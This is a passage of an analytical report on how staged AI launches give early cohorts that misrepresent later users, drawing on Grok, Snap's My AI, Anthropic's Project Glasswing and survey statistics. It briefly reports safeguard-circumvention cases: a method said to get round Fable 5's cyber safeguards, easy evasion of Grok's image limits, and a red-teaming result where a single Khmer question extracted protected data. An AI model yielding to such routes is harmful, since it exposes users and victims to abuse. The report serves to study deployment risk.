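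Opening a product to everyone can add more harm than the number of malicious users suggests. Once someone publishes a method that works, others can copy it, so the harm rate among malicious users may jump overnight. One user can also have hundreds of victims, so the rate of harm per user can look low even when many people suffer. Common Sense Media (2026) reported in January that the chatbot Grok and its parent company, xAI, were under investigation over the spread of explicit AI-generated images of women and children. Grok is built into the social network X, so people could immediately post what they had made, and others could see what to ask for. As with Tay, a private trial would have lacked the audience that made the abuse attractive.

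Published statistics about new users can miss these people too. OpenAI excluded banned users and everyone under 18 from its analysis of how people's use of ChatGPT deepens in the months after they sign up. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a developer planning a launch needs to know about both groups.

### Could developers have seen them coming?

A developer can name all of these groups before a launch, so it could test the product with actors or simulated users in their place instead of waiting for the real ones. Common Sense Media did something similar with invented teenagers. The record suggests that people foresaw most of the harms, though the developers did not always do so themselves.

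OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it expected people to use the model for spam and disinformation. In March 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI announced its automatic age estimates, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, in part because the service did not check users' ages. Later in 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

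OpenAI was testing for suicide and self-harm well before October 2025, but it didn't add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for new models until then. More than a year earlier, its red-teamers had shown a fondness for ChatGPT's voice mode that hinted at emotional attachment. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most evaluations in this field have focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in how models handle less urgent conversations.

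OpenAI was surprised by how people used the product, especially how many asked it for deeply personal advice. The harm could also develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A test that sends one alarming message and grades the reply would miss this drift, even if its designers had thought to test for psychosis.

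The people affected also included insiders. Wilkins (2025), in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned*, reported alarm in the industry after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a mental health breakdown linked to ChatGPT. A developer that looks for vulnerable people only among teenagers and newcomers could overlook them among the people it invites to early access.

Simulated users are useful but answer only part of the question:

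harms = people in the situation × chance of a bad reply × chance that a bad reply leads to harm

Simulation can estimate the chance of a bad reply. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Its automated graders rated the earlier version as following OpenAI's guidelines 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. This is strong evidence that the model improved on those cases. However, OpenAI chose them because models tended to get them wrong, so it cautioned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use.

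Health statistics can help estimate how many vulnerable people will use a product. About 5% of American adults say they have seriously considered suicide in the past year. If ChatGPT's first 100 million users had been similar, about 5 million of them would have been in this group. OpenAI could have made that calculation before the launch, but it could not have known how many of these people would tell a chatbot. The chance that a bad reply leads to harm is even harder to estimate in advance, because it would be unethical to run a trial that gave suicidal people dangerous replies.

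## Starting with subscribers, developers or companies

When a company opens its AI system first to subscribers, developers or businesses, people can use it only if someone pays, writes a program or signs a contract. These barriers keep many people away until general availability. The company's choice of barrier affects who gets in early and how much of their use it can see.

### A fee that did not keep teenagers out

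A monthly fee discourages people who are only mildly curious, and paying by card is harder for a child than for an adult. People who pay for a chatbot probably also have a purpose, such as saving time at work. The developer has their billing details and knows how long they stay subscribed, so it can learn more about them than about free users. But the billing details identify the cardholder, who may be the user's parent. Unhappy subscribers can also cancel. If the 100 unhappiest of 1,000 subscribers leave after a month, the second month's figures cover only the 900 who wanted to stay.

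Snap launched My AI, a chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat, on 27 February 2023. At first it was only for subscribers to Snapchat+, which cost $3.99 a month according to Fortune (2023). Snap began opening it to everyone on 19 April. ETCentric's *'My AI' Will Be Free for All* gives 3 million subscribers and 750 million monthly users, so the paid stage could reach at most 0.4% of Snapchat's audience.

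Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later obtained figures on the ages of British users, which it gives in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

| Group of British users | Period | Share aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Snapchat+ subscribers | March 2023 | 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users, paid stage | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
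| Monthly My AI users | April 2023 | 13% |
| Daily Snapchat users | May 2024 | 14.5% |

Teenagers were apparently more likely than adults to subscribe, and teenage subscribers were about 1.6 times as likely as adult subscribers to use My AI on a given day. The 13% for April is not strictly comparable, because it counts anyone who opened the chatbot once that month, including adults who tried it and lost interest. Even so, the paid stage clearly did not lack teenagers.

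To take invented rates, if teenagers suffered ten serious harms per 100,000 user-months and adults suffered one, the overall rate would be 4.2 with the paid stage's mix of ages and 2.2 with April's. On age alone, My AI's early cohort was a harsher test than the public.

The subscriber release was probably gentler in another respect. Snap told the ICO that it sometimes releases features on Snapchat+ first to see how its most engaged users receive them, and these users had paid for a package that included My AI. After the wider release, the chatbot sat at the top of everyone's chat list, above their friends, and Common Sense Media notes that users who wanted to opt out had to buy a Snapchat+ subscription. A 14-year-old who never wanted a chatbot, but turned to it one night because it was there, belongs to a different stratum from a 14-year-old subscriber.

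### What Snap learned in seven weeks

On 4 April, Snap (2023) reported that 0.01% of My AI's responses had broken its rules, often because the chatbot repeated inappropriate words from a user's question. Fifteen days later, Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) said that 99.5% of responses conformed to its guidelines, which implies that 0.5% did not, 50 times the earlier rate.

The difference can't be due to new users, because Snap published the second figure on the day it announced the wider release. Snap may have changed its definition of a bad response or its way of finding them. Subscribers were sending nearly 2 million messages a day. If each message got one response, the first rate would mean about 200 bad responses a day and the second about 10,000. Anyone using these figures to predict the next stage would have had to find out what Snap was counting before considering whether its subscribers were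 representative.

The paid stage was also small. At 2 million messages a day, it would have produced about 100 million in total. Snap's *Early Insights on My AI* reports 10 billion conversations by 31 May.

During those weeks, Snap began using people's birth dates so that the chatbot would consistently take their age into account, and it added moderation technology that could help it suspend people who misused the service. But when it announced the release to everyone, it was still preparing the tool that would let parents see whether their children were talking to My AI.

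The ICO's inquiry suggests that the paid stage had less effect on Snap's risk assessment. Snap asked the regulator for a meeting in March, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after all British users got access. In October, the ICO (2023) announced a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to users' data before the launch, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing British users' data for My AI until Snap had done an adequate assessment.

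The first four versions of Snap's assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high", which should have obliged the company to consult the regulator, the ICO, before launching. Snap said it had meant to write "medium" and nobody had noticed the mistake. The ICO accepted this, but said it was odd that such an important error had survived four versions of a supposedly rigorous process. Snap dated the second version 13 April, by which time teenagers had made up about a third of My AI's daily users for six weeks.

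In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without enforcement. It found that the fifth version of Snap's risk assessment, from November 2023, complied with the law and that Snap had not broken its duty to consult. ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it would keep monitoring My AI. The inquiry concerned personal data, so it did not settle whether the chatbot's replies had hurt anyone. It did show that a company can have many teenagers in its early cohort and still fail to produce an adequate written assessment of the risks to them before the next stage.

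### Grok: a fee introduced after the abuse

Grok instead offered image editing free on X first and charged for it later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that, by early January 2026, researchers had found Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them. By 9 January, Grok was telling people who asked for an image in a post that only paying subscribers could have one.

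Part of the argument for charging was that X could identify paying users. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, pointed out that only people who had given full account and payment details could now use the feature. An abuser whom X can identify may be deterred, and the police may be able to find one who is not. But identification deters people only if they expect someone to act on it, and it does not remove images that already exist.

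The fee also covered only part of the service. Gold's *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation* reported that it applied to just one of the ways to use Grok on X, and that the "edit image" button remained. TechSpot (2026) added that anyone could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app, which did not publish them. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky" and accused Musk of trying to make money from the abuse.

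A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes from Grok after the change. That is some evidence that the fee helped, but a drop in public images could have several causes. As an invented example, suppose Grok had been posting 5,000 such images an hour. After the change, subscribers create 1,000 an hour in public, and people who refuse to pay create 3,000 an hour in the app. The public count has fallen by 80%, but the total has fallen by only 20%. Someone who counts only public posts would mistake a fall in the reporting rate for a fall in the harm rate.

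Moving the images out of public view may still have reduced the harm, because fewer people would see them and fewer would learn which requests produce them. But a woman who never sees an image of herself can't complain about it, and the person who made it can still send it to her colleagues.

Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X soon decided charging was not enough and announced wider restrictions on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and the rule applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers". TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that people could easily get round it. X was under pressure from governments, so its decision does not prove that subscribers were still abusing the tool in large numbers. But nothing in the episode suggests that paying users can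 be trusted with a system that will undress strangers on request. The fee probably reduced public abuse mainly because fewer people could use the most visible route.

### From the GPT-3 waitlist to other people's apps

In June 2020, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 first to programmers who joined a waitlist. Their programs sent text to the model and received replies through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI reviewed apps before their makers could offer them widely. By March 2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, and that November OpenAI dropped the waitlist for programmers in supported countries.

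This order can reveal misuse if one of the applications gives the public enough freedom in what they enter. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, could type anything they liked. In 2021, OpenAI found that some were generating sexual stories involving children, and the game's maker, Latitude, introduced a filter that also blocked some innocent stories. An application that summarised company reports could have run for years without exposing this problem.

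Applications change the evidence because their makers add their own instructions and filters. My AI is a good example, since it used OpenAI's models through the API. The ICO decision describes what happened when someone sent it a message:

1. Snap passed the message to OpenAI along with some of the user's earlier messages, whether the user's stated age was 13 to 17, sometimes the user's city, and Snap's guidelines for how the chatbot should respond.
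2. OpenAI's model wrote a reply.
3. Snap checked the reply against a list of terms and, if it found one, showed the user an error message instead.

Certain messages triggered vetted information and self-help resources. A good safety record for My AI would therefore reflect the combined effect of the model, Snap's guidelines and Snap's filters.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one message in 1,000 and an app's filter stops 95% of those replies. The app's users will see a harmful reply to one message in 20,000. If the model's developer then releases its own chatbot without a similar filter, its users will see 20 times as many harmful replies per message, even if they are the same sort of people. An app's users can also see more harmful replies than the chatbot's users, because a careless app maker may remove warnings or tell the model to be as flattering as possible.

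In this arrangement, the model's developer could see the original reply but not whether the filter had stopped it. The app maker would know what reached the user and might receive complaints, but would have no obvious reason to pass them on to the developer.

Large launches now seldom start with developers alone. In March 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to ChatGPT's paying subscribers on the same day that it opened a waitlist for the API. Some specialised tools still go to developers first. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* links to a preview of a specification that helps AI agents operate physical devices safely. The company is opening the preview first to research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. People there are experienced in working around dangerous machines, so a year without injuries among them would be weak evidence that a similar device would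 be safe in a kitchen with a toddler.

### How API use differs from chat

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, measures the difference. Over one week in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat app and a million exchanges from its API, then used Claude to classify them.

| Measure | API | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
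| Use for work | 74% | 46% |
| User hands over a task with little back-and-forth | 64% | 32% |
| Automated use of all kinds | About 75% | 45% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 15% | 8% |
| Teaching and coursework tasks | 4% | 16% |
| Arts, design and entertainment tasks | 6% | 11% |
| Estimated time for a person to do the task alone | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude judged the task successful | 49% | 67% |

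About 26% of API use had nothing to do with work, compared with 54% in the chat app. If a harm occurred only in non-work use, and at the same rate in non-work use of the API and the app, its overall rate would be about twice as high in the app. A developer could allow for a factor of two fairly easily.

Allowing for harms that the API data can't reveal would be much harder. API requests aren't linked to earlier ones, so Anthropic could analyse only one prompt and one reply at a time. If someone drifted towards a delusion over three weeks of messages through another company's app, the data would contain hundreds of separate exchanges, most of which might look harmless. The same limitation may explain part of the gap in success rates, because a chat user can correct a misunderstanding in the next message.

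These figures compare two channels running at the same time, not an early stage with a later one. Programmers who use a mature API may differ from those on GPT-3's waitlist. Claude also rated its own success, and Anthropic claims only that such measures are directionally accurate.

Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of the chat app had grown from 35% to 42% of conversations by February 2026. Part of the increase came from a fall in coursework, which Anthropic attributed partly to winter holidays, but a rise in sign-ups had also brought in more casual users. Personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier.

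People who had joined at least six months earlier also had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic accounted for task, model, country and type of use. They may have learned to write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have left. In either case, a developer that measured failures among its long-standing users would underestimate how often newcomers run into them.

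### Companies and the logs they keep

When a company adopts an AI system, it usually signs a contract that limits what its staff may do, and an administrator can switch off features or close accounts. Employees may also receive training, and they have colleagues who may catch mistakes. If a chatbot gives an accountant the wrong tax rate, a colleague may notice before the client files a return, whereas a self-employed plumber who gets the same answer at home may not discover the error until a penalty arrives.

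Employees also ask for different things at different times. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the personal share of conversations in its chat app and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, people asked for fewer business letters and slide decks, and more often sought emotional support or asked medical questions. Requests for advice on sleep peaked at around 5 a.m. An office trial that ran from Monday to Friday would miss much of this personal use.

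Contracts can make harm rarer but also harder to see. Many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Automated checks can still examine each exchange as it happens, but according to the Anthropic announcement this isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and each task may look innocent. Thieves also steal companies' login details, which a developer can't easily detect without watching for unusual patterns over time.

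Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days when it launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, in June 2026. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries, and less than three months later CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company had changed course. Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring will look for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee will have to review them. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications.

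Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI has been testing with early customers. It looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal.

Both designs are sensible compromises between privacy and security, but they could still lead a developer to underestimate how often businesses misuse its model, because customers may not report every warning. Suppose, hypothetically, that monitoring catches half of all serious misuse and customers report one warning in five. The developer would learn of 10% of the misuse, compared with 50% if it read the warnings itself. Customers could prevent much of this loss by sharing the number and type of warnings without sharing the conversations.

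### What vetted defenders can show

Claude Mythos Preview had an even more select early cohort. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic feared such a capable model could make large cyberattacks more likely. By June, about 50 initial partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

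That is very strong evidence of what the model can do, but it may overstate what an outside attacker could do against commercial software, because the partners could give the model their own source code and had engineers who understood it. An attacker would be at less of a disadvantage with open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

The results are much less informative about misuse. A rough formula for successful misuse is

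successful misuse = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the result works

A programme that admits only vetted defenders keeps the first term close to zero, so it will record little misuse however weak the safeguards are. Defenders' success in finding flaws suggests that the third term could be high for a skilled attacker. Their work reveals almost nothing about the second term, because they are allowed to do what the safeguards are meant to stop others from doing.

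Anthropic tested the safeguards separately before it released Fable 5. Its own staff, outside testers, and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to break them, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyberattack abilities. Even so, on 12 June, days after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone in response.

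Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government appeared to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter had given no details of its concern.

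Whoever was right about the danger, defenders make this kind of request every day. Glasswing participants could have made thousands of identical requests without a bad outcome, because they wanted to repair the software. A stranger might make the same request as the first step of an attack, and observing defenders can't show how often that would happen.

The first partners were also unrepresentative of other defenders. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it said that the new group covered industries that had not been well represented, such as power, water and healthcare, and that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. A large technology company can assign a whole team to 500 newly discovered flaws, while a hospital with two IT staff, or a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, may be unable to cope with 50.

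Attackers could no longer use any flaw that Project Glasswing's partners repaired before the public release, regardless of how representative the partners were. An early stage can therefore make the next stage safer even if it provides poor evidence about how safe that next stage will be.

In late June, the US government let more than 100 trusted American organisations resume using Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026), and it later lifted its export controls. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that verified security teams in the US public sector could use it through Amazon's government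 cloud.

The public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work and Fable 74.6%, a gap it attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. With both versions in use, the company can learn how much the model can do from vetted users and see how well the safeguards hold up against unvetted ones. Users of Fable 5 also complained that its safeguards blocked too much, a problem that vetted defenders with fuller access would be less likely to notice.

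### Who is missing from each order

| First group | People mostly missing | Uses mostly missing | Harm the developer may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | People who can't or won't pay, and people who never wanted the feature | Idle, occasional use | Bad experiences of people who cancel, and misuse that moves to a free route |
| Programmers | Members of the public who use the model without an app's instructions and filters | Coursework and long personal conversations | Harm that builds up over many exchanges, or that only the app maker hears about |
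| Companies, including vetted defenders | Children, people outside work, small organisations with few technical staff, and attackers | Private questions at night and weekends, and attempts to get round safeguards | Misuse recorded only in the customer's own logs |

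## Recruiting a more representative early cohort

A developer that starts with subscribers, programmers or companies can still recruit some of the people those groups leave out. It has four main ways to do so, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation: anyone may join | The developer's own choice of testers | Everything that makes some people volunteer and others not |
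| Quotas: anyone may join until their group is full | Imbalances in traits the developer counts, such as age or country | Differences between volunteers and other people in the same group |
| Stratified recruitment: the developer invites people at random within each group, with extra invitations for small, high-risk groups | Self-selection before the invitation, and a shortage of people from small groups | Refusal, dropout, and high-risk people whom the developer can't identify in advance |
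| Random percentage: the developer switches the product on for a small share of all eligible users | Selection on every trait, including ones nobody has thought of | Groups that the rules exclude, people who aren't users yet, and very small groups |

A quota for people over 65 will tend to fill up with those who spend a lot of time online. A random draw avoids this, but the developer needs a list to draw from, so it works best for a new feature in an existing product. Software typically combines each account number with a code for the launch, scrambles the result into a number, and switches the feature on for accounts whose number falls below a cutoff. This keeps the same people in the test throughout, and a new code selects a different group for the next launch. The draw should be by account, because a draw by visit would favour heavy users.

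The share can be tiny. A company with 100 million users needs only 0.05% of them for a cohort of 50,000.

### Refusal, dropout and exclusion

If the developer asks people before switching the product on, some will refuse. Suppose it draws a representative sample for the chatbot in the earlier example, and 60% of low-risk users accept but only 30% of high-risk users do. The high-risk share falls from 4% of those invited to 2% of those who accept, and the developer measures about 3 harms per 100,000 user-months instead of 4.96.

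Refusal is common even among people who already like the technology. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) invited 80 regular chatbot users, balanced by gender and politics, to use its own chatbot for two weeks, and about 60% enrolled. Others leave after they start. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recruited 430 people in Britain for a survey, and 391 finished on time. The 39 who didn't could have included every member of a group that made up 4% of the recruits, because that group would have had only 17 people.

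Random selection also cannot include people whom the rules exclude, as doctors learned from the heart drug spironolactone. In 1999, the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) found that it cut deaths in severe heart failure by 30%. The drug can raise potassium in the blood to dangerous levels. According to *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, severely high potassium occurred in 2% of the patients on spironolactone and 1% of those on a placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the trial had excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium, who were especially likely to develop dangerous levels.

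Juurlink and colleagues, in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), studied older patients in Ontario after the trial. Among those recently hospitalized with heart failure and taking ACE inhibitors, which also raise potassium, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000. The researchers estimated 560 extra admissions and 73 extra hospital deaths in 2001 alone.

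Doctors were prescribing the drug to older and sicker patients than RALES had studied. In an American study that *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites, 31% of cases did not meet the trial's criteria. Selection was probably not the only cause, since Juurlink and colleagues also thought closer blood monitoring might have helped. But randomly assigning patients in RALES could not show how the drug would affect people who were never eligible. Similarly, releasing an AI system to a random 1% of adult, English-speaking users cannot show how it would affect teenagers or Burmese speakers.

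### Attempts to recruit more widely

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used quotas to collect opinions on chatbots from an unusually wide range of people. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models and rate the answers. They recruited through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. For Britain and the US, Prolific supplied samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. All of them spoke English, and only 10% were unfamiliar with language models.

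Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of people matters. They let randomly drawn groups of participants pick a model for everyone, then checked how well it suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, models picked by groups of 100 white people suited the whole population slightly better on average than those picked by representative groups of 100, but they left non-white people worse off. A developer that tracks only average harm could likewise miss greater harm to one group.

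In a larger successor, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used stratified recruitment to enroll 23,404 people in Britain and the US across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. They aimed for similar numbers in each group, so British Green supporters made about as many comparisons as Labour supporters. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

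Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that carefully chosen samples matter. Their study also shows that even a well-recruited sample can reveal little if the task is wrong. When participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, against 10% when they chose an overall winner. Most had chatted for only a few turns about a subject of their choice, which may have given them little reason to notice a danger. The researchers also removed people who repeatedly sent one-word or copied messages. This group made up less than 1.6% of participants, but some of them may simply have found writing difficult.

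Participants can also choose only among the answers a study shows them. If those answers all lean the same way, even a perfectly representative sample can't choose a different one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models, so the models' English answers matched only 41% of those preferences.

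Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recruited testers for their languages and cultures. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes a test of four models in late 2024 by 54 experts from nine Asian countries in person and more than 300 people from seven countries online. Before the test, experts from each country listed the stereotypes that worried them most. India's list included caste and South Korea's included physical appearance, which a developer in California might not have thought of.

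IMDA told the testers to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. In half a day, they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single message. About 69% were in regional languages, although IMDA notes that the testers' fluency influenced that share. Calculating a failure rate for each language would also require the number of attempts in that language.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a follow-up on leaks of private data, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, but needed only one simple question in Khmer. This is a single result, but a cohort that spoke only English could not have found it.

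### How many high-risk people to recruit

Giving every group the same number of places, as Petrova and colleagues roughly did, is useful for comparing groups. A developer that wants to measure the overall harm rate can do better with a formula that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For a fixed number of testers, the most precise estimate comes from making

recruits from each stratum proportional to population share × standard deviation

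For a rare event that either happens to someone or doesn't, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of its probability. High-risk users of the chatbot suffer 100 times as many serious harms as low-risk users, so their standard deviation is about ten times as large. Low-risk users therefore get a weight of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, and high-risk users get 0.04 × 10 = 0.40. High-risk users should make up 0.40 / 1.36, or about 29%, of recruits.

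The developer has to guess the risks before the test, but because the formula takes a square root, a wrong guess has a fairly small effect on the mix of recruits. If the developer believed that high-risk users were only ten times as likely to come to harm as other users, it would still take about 12% of its recruits from that group, three times their share of the population.

| 50,000 testers for one month | Representative cohort | Neyman allocation |
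|---|---|---|
| High-risk testers | 2,000 | 14,700 |
| Expected serious harms | 2.5 | 15 |
| Chance that no high-risk tester comes to harm | 14% | Under one in a million |
| Typical error in the estimated public rate, per 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The raw harm rate in the Neyman cohort would be about 30 per 100,000, six times the public's, so the developer must give each high-risk tester less weight when it estimates the public rate.

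### Fifteen people instead of two or three

The more informative cohort would also suffer more harm. A developer could argue that 12 or 13 extra harms would be few compared with those prevented if the test led to a fix, since the chatbot would seriously harm about 5,000 people a month if it reached 100 million users unchanged. But the developer would be seeking out 12,700 additional vulnerable people because they were more likely to get hurt, and most of the benefit would go to others.

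Neyman's formula also minimises the number of testers, when it should minimise the number of people harmed. A representative cohort would need about 134,000 testers to match the precision of the 50,000, but only about seven of them would be seriously harmed. For rare harms, no other mix can estimate the overall rate as precisely with fewer people hurt. When recruits differ in cost, statisticians divide each stratum's weight by the square root of the cost per recruit. If the cost is the chance of harm, its square root cancels the standard deviation in the weight and leaves only the population share.

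Oversampling therefore makes most sense when places are scarce or when the developer needs a separate figure for the high-risk group. If none of 2,000 high-risk testers came to harm in a month, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 150 per 100,000 for that group's monthly rate of harm. With 14,700 testers, the limit would be about 20. Recruiting more high-risk testers causes extra harm only if the chatbot is unsafe. The developer can limit that harm by admitting these testers in batches and stopping after two or three serious harms, provided it learns of the harms quickly.

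### When a group should not be exposed

A supervised study can avoid much of this conflict by counting dangerous replies instead of injuries. Suppose one in 20 dangerous replies leads to serious harm. The chatbot harms 0.1% of high-risk users a month, so about 2% would receive a dangerous reply each month. The developer would need about 3,000 high-risk testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious harm, but only about 150 for the same chance of seeing a dangerous reply. Clinicians could read the conversations as they happened and step in. The study would not show how often such replies lead to harm at home, and people may confide less if they know a clinician is reading.

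Clinicians can also play the patient, which puts no real patients at risk, but they know which symptoms to mention and a real patient may not. A guardian can consent for a child and stay nearby, although a teenager is unlikely to type her worst thoughts with a parent in the room.

Simulated users, which are language models playing people, are cheaper than real users and can't be hurt, but they did much better in the Oxford medical trial than the people they replaced. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and didn't show realistic frustration, so the AI agents being tested succeeded more often with them than with people.

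*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated shoppers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so simulation may be least reliable for some of the groups that early cohorts tend to miss. The British survey mentioned earlier, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, suggests that simulations also poorly capture how people's beliefs change. This matters because many harms depend on whether someone believes a bad answer.

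Simulators may be better at comparing versions. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulators with user profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing. If this also holds for sensitive conversations, a developer could use simulated teenagers to choose the safer of two models.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under *Article 60*, a company that wants to test such a system on people before selling it must submit a plan to a national authority and get approval, although no reply within 30 days usually counts as approval. The test may last six months and can be extended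 once by six more. Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses, and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The article requires that participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability are "appropriately protected". It does not define that phrase, and it neither bans such people from tests nor requires companies to include them. The consent rule protects people but brings back the problem of refusal, because a company can't switch on an unreleased high-risk system for a random 1% of people without asking them.

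An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, left these protections in place while postponing the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, including cars and aircraft. The rules on consent and vulnerable people also apply to these tests, but the rule about reversing decisions does not, perhaps because the harm from a crash cannot be reversed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards on real-world testing.

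A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. A developer could therefore give a new version to a random sample of European users, including teenagers, without meeting Article 60's conditions, though data protection law would still apply.

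## Reweighting early evidence to match the later population

A developer that couldn't recruit a representative cohort can try to correct its results by counting some testers more heavily than others. Pollsters have done this for decades, and once used it to get a good estimate of an American presidential election from a survey of mostly young male video gamers. Reweighting is harder for rare harms, because the developer has few of the testers who matter most.

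### Counting one tester as twenty

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer divides its testers into strata, measures the harm rate in each, and averages the rates using the strata's shares of the target population:

corrected harm rate = sum over strata of (target share × harm rate measured in the early cohort)

This is the same as weighting each tester by their stratum's share of the target population divided by its share of the early cohort. In the chatbot example, high-risk users are 4% of the target population and 0.2% of the early cohort, so each high-risk tester gets a weight of 20. Each low-risk tester gets a weight of about 0.96.

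Suppose 1,000,000 early testers use the chatbot for a month and the results match expectations exactly. Ten of the 998,000 low-risk testers and two of the 2,000 high-risk testers come to serious harm. The uncorrected overall rate is 1.2 per 100,000, and reweighting corrects it to the true rate of 4.96 per 100,000.

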